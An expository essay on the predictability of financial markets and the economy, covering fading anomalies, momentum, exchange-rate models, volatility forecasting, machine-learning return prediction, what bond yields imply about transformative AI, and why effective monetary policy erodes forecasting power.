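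Part of the decline comes from a change in which companies join the S&P 500, rather than from traders exploiting the pattern. Over 70 per cent of additions now come from the S&P MidCap index of medium-sized companies, up from about half in the 1990s. Funds that track the MidCap index have to sell these shares when S&P 500 funds have to buy them. In the mid-1990s, when few funds tracked the MidCap index, companies that moved up from it gained 10.2 per cent. In the 2010s they lost 1.8 per cent, while companies that joined the S&P 500 directly still gained 5.4 per cent. With 70 per cent of additions moving up, those figures average about 0.4 per cent, far below the gain for companies that joined directly.

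Greenwood and Sammon also looked for traders who buy before the announcement. They found only mixed evidence, since prices in the 20 trading days beforehand behave much as they used to. The kinds of companies joining the index have also changed, but this explains little of the decline.

They estimate that $M$ fell by a factor of about 20, even after allowing for the sales by MidCap funds. Lower trading costs explain some of this, but they fell too little and too early to explain it all. Banks have built teams that specialise in index changes, and other institutions now sell to the index funds when the funds need to buy. Total institutional ownership hardly changes when a company joins the index, even though index funds buy 7 or 8 per cent of its shares. Timmermann and Granger would expect sellers to wait for this predictable demand, but sellers took more than 20 years to catch up with the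 growth of index funds.

Morningstar's *Investors can't rely on the "index-effect" for a quick buck* reports that S&P's own research found a similar decline. The median gain between announcement and joining fell from 8.32 per cent in 1995–99 to −0.04 per cent in 2011–21. The evidence is less clear for the Russell indices, where returns on joining companies also fell, but by too little to rule out chance.

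### Why momentum is the hardest case

In 1993 Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman reported that shares which had recently done well kept beating those which had done badly, by 1.0 to 1.5 per cent a month. In 2001 they found that returns from this pattern, known as momentum, had risen since their original paper. If patterns vanish once traders know them, momentum should be among the first to disappear, because anyone can calculate it from past prices and few findings in finance are better known.

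One reason may be that trading on momentum can strengthen it for a time. Investors who buy rising shares push the price up further, which makes the signal look stronger to the next investor. When investors buy cheap shares instead, the price rises and the next investor can see that the bargain has shrunk. In 2009 the economist Jeremy Stein pointed out that momentum traders can't tell from the price whether too many others are already following the same strategy.

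Momentum also sometimes loses a lot of money quickly, as it did in 2009 when the shares that had fallen most rebounded. A fund that loses that much may also lose its clients, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model. This could keep enough money away for the pattern to survive, and might even make its return a risk premium. But in a 2026 survey by Welch, cited by Chen and Welch, academics had the most faith in momentum and profitability and considered neither to be a reward for risk.

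Researchers disagree about whether more capital has weakened momentum. Ronen Israel and Tobias Moskowitz found little evidence that changes in trading costs or in ownership by hedge funds and other institutions had affected it, while Samuel Hanson and Adi Sunderam concluded that more capital had lowered its returns. Chen and Welch found that momentum has been "essentially dead" among larger companies since 2005. Two variants that use seasonal patterns in past returns still earned about 0.5 per cent a month, before any correction for luck.

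That record is consistent with patterns vanishing once traders know them, but only if that can take well over a decade. The record is also too short to be conclusive, because 20 poor years that include the crash of 2009 could still be bad luck.

### Forecasts of the whole market

Besides predicting which shares will do better than others, economists have tried to forecast whether shares as a whole will beat a riskless investment, using dividends, interest rates and dozens of other variables. Goyal and Welch (2008), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, found that these variables often fitted past data, but that none would have helped an investor who had only the information available at the time.

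*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) repeated the exercise with data up to 2021 and added 29 variables from more recent papers. More than a third of the new variables no longer fitted even the full historical record, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. A few still performed reasonably well.

An earlier version of the study, with data to 2020, lists 54 tests, 38 of which had a negative out-of-sample R-squared. One monthly forecast based on the valuations of many individual shares had an R-squared of 3.8 per cent in sample and −2.2 per cent out of sample. The best result was 16.7 per cent, for a yearly forecast based on accruals, the part of company profits not yet received as cash. Yearly data provide few independent observations, and the best of 54 results will look impressive partly by luck.

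These failures are poor evidence that traders destroyed a pattern, because many of the patterns may never have existed. Chen and Zimmermann reviewed 21 variables that the original papers had reported as useful for forecasting in real time. When Goyal and his colleagues repeated the tests, only 10 had even the same sign, and none was significant at the 1 per cent level. Patterns among individual shares have held up much better in repeated tests. However, *Do Anomalies Really Predict Market Returns?* applied machine learning to these patterns in 42 countries and found that, as a group, they could not forecast the market as a whole.

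A real pattern in the whole market would also be harder for traders to detect and remove than one across individual shares. They can test a rule for choosing shares on thousands of companies each month, but each month has only one market return. A market-wide pattern that fails out of sample may therefore still be real, but too weak for anyone to measure well enough to trade on.

### Exchange rates and the random walk

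Some currency patterns seem to have faded as Timmermann and Granger described. Christopher Neely, Paul Weller and Joshua Ulrich reported in 2009 that simple trend-following rules had made genuine profits in currency markets in the 1970s and 1980s, but that these profits had disappeared by the early 1990s. Profits from less familiar rules had declined but probably not disappeared. Pesaran found little relation between one day's return and the next day's for the euro and the yen between 2000 and 2009. The Australian dollar tended to reverse the previous day's move very slightly, but only when the sample included the financial crisis.

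Forecasts based on economics have done no better. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading models, which explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and similar "fundamentals". Over horizons of up to a year, none reliably beat the forecast that the exchange rate would not change, although Meese and Rogoff had given the models the actual future values of the fundamentals, which no real forecaster could have known.

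It is tempting to conclude that fundamentals don't matter for exchange rates. Charles Engel and Kenneth West showed in 2005 why this doesn't follow. In many models, the exchange rate $s_t$ depends on current and expected future fundamentals:

$$s_t = (1-b)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} b^j\,E[f_{t+j} \mid I_t]$$

Here $f$ is the fundamental and $b$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the future matters. Suppose that half of any change in the fundamental carries over into the next quarter, so that $\Delta f_t = 0.5\,\Delta f_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is news. The change in the exchange rate is then

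$$\Delta s_t = \frac{0.5\,(1-b)}{1-0.5b}\,\Delta f_{t-1} + \frac{1}{1-0.5b}\,\varepsilon_t$$

Only the first term is predictable, and it shrinks towards zero as $b$ approaches 1. If $b$ is 0.5, last quarter's change in the fundamental explains about 8 per cent of the variance of the next change in the exchange rate. If $b$ is 0.98, close to the values that Engel and West considered realistic for quarterly data, it explains about 0.01 per cent. In both cases, the fundamental is equally predictable, with an R-squared of 25 per cent, and completely determines the exchange rate.

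A share's predictable fall on paying a dividend is likewise negligible if the dividend is tiny compared with the price. With $b$ at 0.98, the current fundamental has a weight of 2 per cent in the exchange rate, and the rest depends on traders' existing expectations. In the model, the exchange rate is therefore close to a random walk from the start, even if traders never found and removed an earlier pattern.

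But the example does not fully explain Meese and Rogoff's result. In the example, someone who knew the fundamental's actual future values could work out every change in the exchange rate exactly, but the models that Meese and Rogoff tested failed even when given such values. The same reasoning can explain that failure only if much of the news that moves currencies concerns fundamentals further in the future, or ones that economists can't measure. If so, exchange rates should help to forecast fundamentals. Engel and West found some evidence of this among the large rich economies, but the relationship was modest and did not hold for every country or variable.

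## What can still be forecast in a competitive market?

The likely size of the next move in a share price or exchange rate is much easier to forecast than its direction. Pesaran writes each return as its sign times its absolute value, and attributes the difficulty of predicting returns to the sign. In daily S&P 500 returns from 2000 to August 2009, the correlation between one day's return and the next day's was −0.07. For absolute returns it was 0.26, and absolute returns more than 120 trading days apart were still significantly correlated.

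In 1982 Robert Engle proposed a model of this clustering, which Tim Bollerslev extended in 1986 under the name GARCH. Here is an example, with returns in per cent:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = 0.02 + 0.08\,r_t^2 + 0.90\,\sigma_t^2$$

The forecast variance for tomorrow, $\sigma_{t+1}^2$, depends on today's squared return and on the forecast made for today. In the long run it averages 1, so a typical daily move is about 1 per cent. Suppose the forecast for today was 1 and the share falls by 4 per cent. Tomorrow's variance is then 0.02 + 1.28 + 0.90 = 2.20, which means a standard deviation of about 1.5 per cent. A rise of 4 per cent would have the same effect. The excess over the long-run average shrinks by 2 per cent a day, so half of it remains after 34 trading days.

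A forecast of large moves in either direction gives traders no reason to expect a profit from buying or selling the share, so they don't remove this pattern. They can trade on the forecast through options, which give the right to buy or sell at a fixed price and are worth more when prices swing widely. Competition then makes option prices reflect the forecast. The turbulence remains predictable, but buying options because of it earns no abnormal return.

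The model is better at forecasting how long turbulence will last than when it will start, because it reacts only after a large move. Extreme days are also more common than a bell curve with a fixed width would imply. In Pesaran's data the standard deviation was 1.39 per cent, so under such a curve a fall of more than 3.24 per cent would happen on one day in a hundred, and the largest one-day fall was 9.88 per cent.

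### Prices that arbitrage ties together

Competition also leaves risk premia in place, and it makes some relations between prices more predictable, because traders profit whenever those relations fail. The standard example is covered interest parity, which links interest rates in two currencies to the forward exchange rate, the rate people can fix today for a later exchange.

Suppose a euro costs 1.10 dollars, one-year interest rates are 5 per cent in dollars and 3 per cent in euros, and there is no risk of default. The forward rate should be

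$$F = 1.10 \times \frac{1.05}{1.03} \approx 1.121$$

If the forward rate were 1.13, a trader could borrow 1.10 dollars, buy a euro, lend it for a year and agree today to sell the resulting 1.03 euros at that rate when the loan is repaid. The sale would bring in 1.164 dollars and the trader would owe 1.155, leaving a certain profit of 0.9 cents. Traders who do this push the forward rate back towards 1.121. They don't need to know what the exchange rate will be in a year, and the forward rate is not a reliable forecast of it.

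Parity held closely for major currencies until the financial crisis. Large gaps then opened as banks struggled to borrow dollars and worried that their trading partners would fail. Smaller gaps persisted long after the crisis ended. Wenxin Du, Alexander Tepper and Adrien Verdelhan reported in 2018 that neither default risk nor trading costs explained them. The gaps were especially wide for contracts that would appear on banks' balance sheets at the end of a quarter, when many banks report to regulators.

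That timing suggests the cost of bank capital matters. If a bank must hold 3 dollars of capital for every 100 dollars of assets, and its shareholders want 10 per cent a year on that capital, even a riskless trade must earn at least 0.3 per cent a year. A predictable gap of 0.2 per cent can therefore last indefinitely.

### How a tiny R-squared can matter

Forecasts of returns themselves have much lower R-squared values than forecasts of volatility, but an investor can gain a lot from a weak forecast. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, worked out how much. They considered an investor who divides money between shares and a riskless asset, likes a high average return and dislikes variance. With no forecast, the investor always holds the same share of wealth in the market and earns an average excess return of $S^2/\gamma$, where $S$ is the market's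 Sharpe ratio and $\gamma$ measures dislike of risk. An investor who knows a forecast with a given $R^2$ holds more shares when the expected return is high and earns

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}\right)$$

When $R^2$ and $S^2$ are both small, a forecast raises an investor's expected excess return by a proportion of approximately $R^2/S^2$, where $R^2$ is the forecast's R-squared and $S$ is the Sharpe ratio. In American data since 1871, the monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, so its square was about 1.2 per cent. A forecast with a monthly R-squared of 0.4 per cent therefore raises the investor's expected excess return by about a third.

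The gain is so large because the average monthly return is also small compared with the noise. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 per cent, a Sharpe ratio of 0.108 means an average excess return of 0.54 per cent. With an R-squared of 0.4 per cent, the forecast is typically about 0.32 percentage points above or below that average. The investor expects an excess return of 0.86 per cent in a good month and 0.22 per cent in a bad one, and so holds about four times as much in shares in the good month.

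Some of the extra return compensates for taking more risk, and frequent trading costs money. Campbell and Thompson therefore also considered an investor who could not sell shares short or borrow more than half of their wealth. After adjusting for the added risk, this investor commonly gained the equivalent of 0.5 percentage points a year, before trading costs.

Forecasts also had to work out of sample. In the early 1930s, for example, a regression on past data had the relation between earnings and returns backwards, so it predicted losses when shares were cheap. Campbell and Thompson imposed what theory implied about the relation instead of estimating it from a short record. This raised the monthly R-squared values for various valuation measures from a range of −0.66 to 0.32 per cent to a range of 0.24 to 0.97 per cent. Their data end in 2005, and Goyal, Welch and Zafirov documented later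 failures, which are a reason for caution.

The formula also helps check claims that seem too good. An R-squared of 5 per cent a month would make the investor's expected excess return more than five times as high. Campbell and Thompson advise suspicion of such results because anyone who could really predict returns that well should already be rich.

### Machine learning and the virtue of complexity

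In 2020 Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu compared machine-learning methods for forecasting the returns on American shares. According to *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), decision trees and neural networks did best, mainly because they captured interactions between predictors that ordinary regressions miss. For instance, a company's recent returns might predict its next return only if the company is small.

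*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) proves that, under its assumptions, simple models severely understate how predictable returns are compared with models that have more parameters than observations. Statisticians usually worry that such complex models will fit accidents in the data, but the paper also reports that they forecast the American market better in practice.

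One test used only 12 months of data to train the model. Random mathematical transformations expanded 15 predictors, such as dividend yields and interest rates, into 12,000. With 12 observations, countless sets of 12,000 coefficients fit the data perfectly. The method uses the set with the smallest coefficients, which limits how widely the forecasts can vary. A market-timing strategy based on these forecasts performed well out of sample.

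Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed what such a model actually calculates. With more predictors than observations, the forecast is just a weighted average of the 12 past returns. The weights depend on how closely conditions in each past month resemble conditions today. In this case the resemblance is roughly

$$k = e^{-2d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two months' values of the 15 original predictors. A month at distance 0.5 scores 0.61, and a month at distance 1 scores 0.14. (The final weights also allow for how much the past months resemble each other.) Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the most recent. The model therefore buys after recent gains, which is a momentum strategy. It also takes larger positions in calm periods, when the predictors move less and the distances are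 shorter.

That strategy happened to make money in the historical data. To test whether the model had learned it from the data, Nagel altered the market's returns so that gains tended to reverse. A model that learned from its data should then have bet on reversals, but this one still followed momentum and had negative abnormal returns. Nagel also scrambled the predictors, removing most of their information but keeping their slow movement and changing volatility, and the strategy did almost as well as with the real ones.

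Kelly and Malamud, two of the original researchers, reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025) that the recent criticisms "have little bearing" on their theory or findings. They argue that the number of parameters overstates a model's effective complexity because the fitting method limits it. In a separate criticism, Daniel Buncic found that the benefit of complexity disappeared when the forecasts from many random sets of transformations were averaged before scoring. Kelly and Malamud point out that averaging many simple models produces a complex one.

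Nagel's experiment with reversed returns seems decisive about the 12-month test, because a model that makes the same bet whatever the data contain has not learned that bet from them. The experiment doesn't refute the theorem or show that complex models fail with longer records. With many decades of data, the same method could draw on months long ago that resembled the present. But Nagel warns that even then the record may be too short for the number of patterns a complex model allows for.

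Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, later examined when complexity helps by comparing this type of model with a forecast of zero. If the penalty on large coefficients is below a certain level, the complex model can't beat the zero forecast, however strong the signal is. If the relation between predictors and returns changes after training, the model needs a stronger signal to beat it. When such a change weakens the signal, it does more damage to the forecasts of models with more random transformations.

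A longer record also has a drawback, because old data may reflect market conditions that no longer hold. Capponi and colleagues used a program to select both the model and the length of the record, and tested it on 17 American industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. Its monthly R-squared was 4.9 per cent, 14 per cent higher than that of the best method with a fixed record length, and the monthly Sharpe ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.33. But they measured R-squared against a forecast of zero, so a forecaster who knew only that shares usually rise would also have scored above zero. The modest gain over existing methods is therefore more informative than the R-squared itself.

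Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, put the monthly R-squared of the best market forecasts at 1 to 2 per cent. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, even that would nearly double or triple an investor's expected excess return. Chen, Kelly and Malamud argue that the true figure is far higher, because a model trained on limited data loses accuracy by fitting noise. If $L$ measures the smallest such loss, the R-squared of someone who knew the true rule must be at least

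$$\frac{R^2_{OS} + L}{1 + L}$$

A model with an out-of-sample R-squared of −10 per cent and an $L$ of 0.4 would imply true predictability of at least 21 per cent. The estimate for the American market is at least 20 per cent. Someone who knew the true rule for predicting returns could multiply the expected excess return by more than 20, yet nobody seems able to learn it from the available data. The estimate also assumes that the unpredictable part of returns has a constant variance, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence on volatility. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that better software will find large predictable returns.

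### Is a price that nobody can beat correct?

The failure of most forecasts might suggest that market prices are right. In 1981 Robert Shiller tested this by comparing share prices with the dividends that companies later paid. Let $p^*$ be the value today of all the dividends that will actually follow, and let $p$ be the price. If the price is the best forecast of that value, then $p^* = p + e$, where the error $e$ is uncorrelated with the price. It follows that

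$$\mathrm{Var}(p^*) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{Var}(e)$$

so prices should vary less than the value they forecast. Shiller found the opposite. Over about a century, share prices were five to thirteen times too volatile for news about dividends to explain.

Critics replied that the test is reliable only if dividends stay close to a steady long-run trend. If they drift away from it, a century of data can fail the test even when investors price shares correctly. Shiller also assumed that investors always require the same return. A share whose dividend $D$ grows at a constant rate $g$ is usually valued at $D/(r-g)$, where $r$ is the required return. With a dividend of 1 dollar, a required return of 7 per cent and growth of 4 per cent, the share is worth about 33 dollars. If the required return falls to 6 per cent, or expected growth rises to 5 per cent, the share is worth 50 dollars. Large swings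 in price may therefore reflect small changes in what investors require or expect.

Chen, Kelly and Malamud offer another explanation, in which rational investors overreact because they have to learn about companies from many noisy signals. These replies show that Shiller's test, like other tests of efficiency, depends on a model of the returns investors require, but they don't show that prices were right.

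In 1986 Lawrence Summers explained why the absence of profitable patterns is weak evidence that prices are right. Suppose a market's price differs from its true value by a percentage with a standard deviation of 20, so that it is at least 20 per cent wrong about a third of the time. Each month 2 per cent of the error disappears and new errors arrive, so an error takes about 34 months to halve. News about true value adds monthly moves of 3 per cent, which brings the standard deviation of monthly returns to 5 per cent. The correlation between one month's return and the next is then

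$$-\frac{(0.02)^2 \times 20^2}{5^2} = -0.0064$$

A researcher would need about 8,000 years of monthly returns for an expected t-statistic of 2.

Someone who knew the true value could forecast returns much better. When the market is 20 per cent too high, its monthly return should be about 0.4 percentage points below normal. Forecasts based on the error would have a monthly R-squared of 0.64 per cent, enough to raise an investor's expected excess return by about half. But real investors have only rough guides to true value, such as the ratio of prices to earnings. The example shows that the usual tests could miss large pricing errors, but it doesn't show that real prices contain such errors.

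The economist Scott Sumner replied in defense of efficient-market theory in a 2018 post on Econlib. He conceded that the theory can't explain some facts, such as the 1987 crash, but argued that a theory of bubbles is meaningless unless it is useful, for example to investors. His example was the NASDAQ index of mostly technology shares, which briefly passed 5,000 in 2000, fell to about 1,300 by the end of 2002 and stood above 7,200 in January 2018. Sumner argued that people who claim the index was obviously too high in 2000 would now have to say it was obviously too low in 2002. He also noted that Shiller had called shares overvalued in 1996 and 2011, before large gains.

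Someone who bought the NASDAQ at 3,750, the middle of the range Sumner thought typical for buyers at the time, would have earned about 3.7 per cent a year before dividends. A buyer at 1,300 would have earned about 12 per cent. This large difference does not show that anyone could have known in advance when to buy. Campbell and Thompson report that valuation ratios in the late 1990s predicted extraordinarily low returns, which did not arrive until the early 2000s.

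Sumner proposes testing bubble theories by whether funds based on them consistently beat index funds. This is a sensible way to test investment advice, but a poor way to test whether prices are right. If pricing errors take years to shrink, a fund with a correct theory can lose money for so long that its clients leave, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model.

### Reading a forecast from interest rates

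A price may contain a forecast of something else even if nobody can predict how the price itself will change. In a 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this idea to transformative AI, meaning AI that would greatly speed up economic growth or threaten human survival. They looked at long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. Lenders must therefore offer a higher rate to get borrowers and savers into balance, or rather, the rate rises until enough people are willing to save. In the simplest model

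$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

where $\rho$ is impatience, $g$ is expected growth in consumption and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility $\gamma$ is 1. If impatience is 1 per cent, expected growth of 2 per cent a year implies a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent implies 11 per cent. A risk of extinction works in the same direction, because people who may not live to spend their savings want to spend sooner. Each percentage point of yearly risk adds about a point to the rate.

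Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low at the time, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. An investor who was sure of the second explanation could bet against long-term bonds. If the 30-year real rate rose from 3 to 11 per cent, a bond making a single payment in 30 years would lose about 89 per cent of its value. But the bet would have to pay off while money was still useful, which limits how many people would want to make it.

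A moderate chance of rapid growth has a smaller effect. Suppose investors see a 20 per cent chance that growth will average 10 per cent over the next decade and an 80 per cent chance that it will average 2 per cent. The ten-year real rate should then be about 4.2 per cent, below the probability-weighted average of 4.6 per cent, because a bond is worth most to its owner if the boom doesn't come.

Uneven gains could weaken the link further, or even reverse it. Suppose each person has a 90 per cent chance that their consumption will rise by 18 per cent next year and a 10 per cent chance that it will fall by 60 per cent, perhaps because they lose their job to AI. Average consumption rises by about 10 per cent. But if people can't insure against the risk of a fall, they want safe savings, and the same model gives a real rate just below zero.

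Caleb Maresca of New York University reaches a similar result in a fuller model with different kinds of people. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, the riskless rate falls to near zero, and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 per cent to more than 20. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a different objection, that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if growth brings new products that people will want to buy, they may keep saving even though they expect to be richer.

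### What bond yields do when new AI models appear

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares yields on American government bonds 15 trading days before and after each major AI model release in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. The paper repeats the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates and finds that a change at least as unusual as the one in ten-year yields would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved similarly, so the fall was not just a change in expected inflation.

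In their model, falling yields mean investors expected slower growth or thought a radical change less likely. A fear of extinction and a hope of unlimited wealth have the same effect in the model, because bonds would be worthless to their owners in either case.

This evidence is suggestive but fragile. The falls were not significant at the usual 5 per cent level over a shorter window, five days on each side of a release. Yields also moved no further than usual around releases but moved down more consistently, which Andrews and Farboodi had not expected. Their main average covers 15 releases, and 15 windows of 30 trading days add up to nearly the whole two years, although some overlap. So plenty of other news could have affected the result. For comparison, the ten-year real yield rose by 0.29 points in ten days in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%,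 Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

A larger version of the study makes it less likely that the result was due to chance, but also makes the result harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) examined 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and again found that yields fell. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress according to a crowdsourced forecast. In the simplest model, good news about growth should raise yields. Investors may have expected faster progress to bring slower growth or a lower risk of catastrophe. They may also have wanted safer savings in a more uncertain world, as in Maresca's model. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether the falls simply reflect pessimism about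 growth.

Real rates have nevertheless risen in 2026. The ten-year American real yield was 2.91 per cent on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), while the ordinary ten-year yield was 5.07 per cent. In September, Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) showed that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February had been in real rates. The economist Tom Lawler compared three models and attributed much of the year's rise in Treasury yields to higher expected short-term rates (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026).

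Greater confidence among investors that an AI boom was coming could have caused this rise, but so could heavier borrowing or an expectation of tighter monetary policy. Taken literally, the simple formula implies that a real rate of 2.91 per cent corresponds to expected growth of about 1.9 per cent a year. That is close to normal and well below what even a 20 per cent chance of 10 per cent growth would imply. But in Maresca's model a low real rate can accompany a boom, so the growth forecast inferred from bond yields depends on which model of savers is right.

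## Why does good economic policy make the economy harder to forecast?

Anyone who forecasts growth or inflation also has to forecast how the central bank will respond. In a July 2022 post on Econlib, Scott Sumner argued that this response is a large part of why the economy is hard to predict. The forecasts people value most are warnings of policy failures, such as a surge in inflation or a deep recession. Forecasters usually base these warnings on what preceded earlier failures, which is nearly always public information. Policymakers have the same information and want to prevent the same failures. If they succeed, failures no longer follow the old warning sign, and forecasters can't use it to predict them.

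Sumner compares this with air crashes. After each crash, investigators look for the cause, and airlines replace the faulty part or retrain their pilots, so past crashes are a poor guide to what will cause the next one. The old pattern breaks even if policymakers learn the wrong lesson, for example by reacting too much this time after reacting too little last time.

Markets can be efficient even if a recession is easy to foresee, as long as share prices already reflect it. Sumner argues that the recession itself should be hard to foresee, because the central bank would have acted to prevent a foreseeable one.

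### How much predictability does policy remove?

Suppose an outcome such as inflation, measured from its average, depends on a pressure $x$ that everyone can see in advance and a surprise $e$ that nobody can. The two are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If policy offsets a share $k$ of the pressure, the outcome is

$$y = (1-k)\,x + e$$

The best forecast is $(1-k)\,x$, and its R-squared is

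$$R^2 = \frac{(1-k)^2}{(1-k)^2 + 1}$$

| Share of the pressure offset | Variance of the outcome | R-squared (%) | Variance of the forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 50 per cent | 1.25 | 20 | 1 |
| 80 per cent | 1.04 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The forecast error is the same in every row because it consists only of the surprise. Better policy makes the economy steadier but forecasts no more or less accurate, so forecasters lose their advantage over someone who always predicts the average.

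Forecasters who don't notice that policy has changed do worse than that. If policy now offsets 80 per cent of the pressure but they still predict $x$, their error has a variance of 1.64, compared with 1.04 if they always predicted the average. An equation that once explained half the variation now has an out-of-sample R-squared of about −58 per cent.

An indicator can therefore be valuable to a central bank even if it has no forecasting power. Woodford's *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy* (1994) asks whether forecasting regressions can show how useful an indicator is. In this example they can't, because when the central bank offsets all of $x$, a regression finds no relation between $x$ and inflation, even though the variance of inflation would double if the bank stopped watching $x$.

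Some predictability remains if forecasters know things that policymakers don't. If the bank could see and offset only half the variance of the pressure, a forecaster who saw all of it would still achieve an R-squared of 33 per cent. Policy also takes time to work, so a central bank can do little about next month's inflation. Good policy should therefore remove predictability over a year or two but leave much of it over a month or a quarter.

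### Slumps that policymakers accept and lessons they miss

Sumner allows two exceptions. First, policymakers may accept a bad outcome because the alternative is worse. In late 1966 and early 1967, the Federal Reserve tightened policy and slowed the growth of total US spending to about 5 per cent a year. It then eased policy because it feared a recession, and spending grew by an average of more than 10 per cent a year over the next 14 years. Sumner thinks it should have kept policy tight, even if that caused a mild recession. A forecaster who knows that inflation is too high and that the central bank intends to lower it has good reason to expect a slump.

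Sumner thought this explained why so many people were confidently forecasting an American recession in 2022. But the following January, Cowen (2023) noted in *Economists finally have a good excuse for being wrong* that the country might bring inflation down without one, contrary to most economists' predictions. A central bank's willingness to accept a slump makes one more likely, but inflation may still fall without one.

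The other exception is a mistake that policymakers have not learned to avoid. Sumner reports that in 2020 and 2021 the economist Robert Hetzel noticed similarities between the Federal Reserve's rhetoric and the policy behind the inflation of the 1960s and 1970s. Inflation then surged. Hetzel gave the warning in time, but Sumner chose the example after it was clear which warning had been right, so it doesn't show that people who study central bankers' rhetoric usually forecast well.

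Forecasters can account for policy by stating what they assume about it. "Inflation will reach 5 per cent unless interest rates rise" can be a correct and useful forecast even if rates rise and inflation stays at 2 per cent. A commenter, Thomas Lee Hutcheson, pointed out that forecasters can predict one outcome because they expect a particular policy. If forecasters can state their assumptions, Sumner goes too far in concluding that they are in an arms race with the Federal Reserve that no progress in macroeconomics can end.

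### Inflation became easier and harder to forecast

American inflation is a good test, because the Federal Reserve began to fight it much harder around 1980. Economists had long forecast inflation with the Phillips curve, which links low unemployment to rising inflation. *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) compared several such forecasts over the previous 15 years, including the Federal Reserve's own, with a naive forecast that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. None was more accurate than the naive forecast, and they predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than a coin toss.

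Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, extended the comparison back to 1970. Their tests were out of sample, although they used the data in their later revised form. For inflation over the next four quarters, their results imply these typical errors (the square root of the average squared error):

| Forecasting method | 1970–83, percentage points | 1984–2004, percentage points |
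|---|---|---|
| Past inflation only, by regression | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Same as the past year | 1.95 | 0.58 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 1.77 | 0.75 |

The Phillips curve's errors fell by more than half, yet it went from the best of the three methods to the worst. Inflation had become easier to forecast in absolute terms, but forecasters found it harder to improve on a simple rule. These comparisons are imprecise, and the naive forecast was not the most accurate at every horizon. Even after 1984, the regression was better at forecasting one quarter ahead.

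To explain the change, Stock and Watson divided inflation into a slowly moving trend and temporary noise. In the 1970s and early 1980s the trend typically shifted by nearly 1.5 percentage points a quarter, measured at an annual rate. After 1990 it shifted by less than 0.2, while the noise stayed about the same size. Because the trend moved so much in the earlier period, a forecaster then should have put about 75 per cent of the weight on the latest figure, by Stock and Watson's estimate. Once the trend steadied, the latest figure was mostly noise and the right weight fell to about 35 per cent. It was then better to average over several quarters, which is roughly what the naive forecast does.

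The choice of benchmark also matters. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* finds little change in the Phillips curve's accuracy relative to a different kind of model, which uses only inflation data and relates current inflation to both its past and future values.

The large fall in absolute errors doesn't fit the simple calculation, in which policy leaves the forecast error unchanged. Smaller surprises could explain the fall, as could faster policy, because a central bank can respond in February to a shock that nobody foresaw in January. If an oil-price rise would otherwise feed into wages and keep inflation high all year, a quick response can limit the later effect on inflation. People who expect that response may also ask for smaller pay rises. Good policy could then both reduce the errors of forecasts made in January and remove their advantage over a naive forecast.

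### The experts lost their advantage too

Expert judgment might still have worked where simple equations failed, so D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2009), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, also examined the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for interest-rate meetings and the median forecast from a survey of professional forecasters. They divided the average squared error of each by that of a naive forecast based on the previous ten years, so a ratio below 1 means the experts did better.

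| Relative squared error, forecasts about a year ahead | 1975–84 | 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, Federal Reserve staff | 0.23 | 1.18 |
| Inflation, professional forecasters | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| Output growth, Federal Reserve staff | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Output growth, professional forecasters | 0.46 | 0.74 |

The staff's typical error for inflation fell from about 1.1 percentage points to 0.7, but the naive forecast improved much more. For output growth, the staff still had smaller errors than the naive forecast after 1985, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The staff kept a clear advantage only in forecasting inflation for the current quarter. Policy can do least to change inflation over so short a period, although the staff also had monthly figures that the naive forecast ignored.

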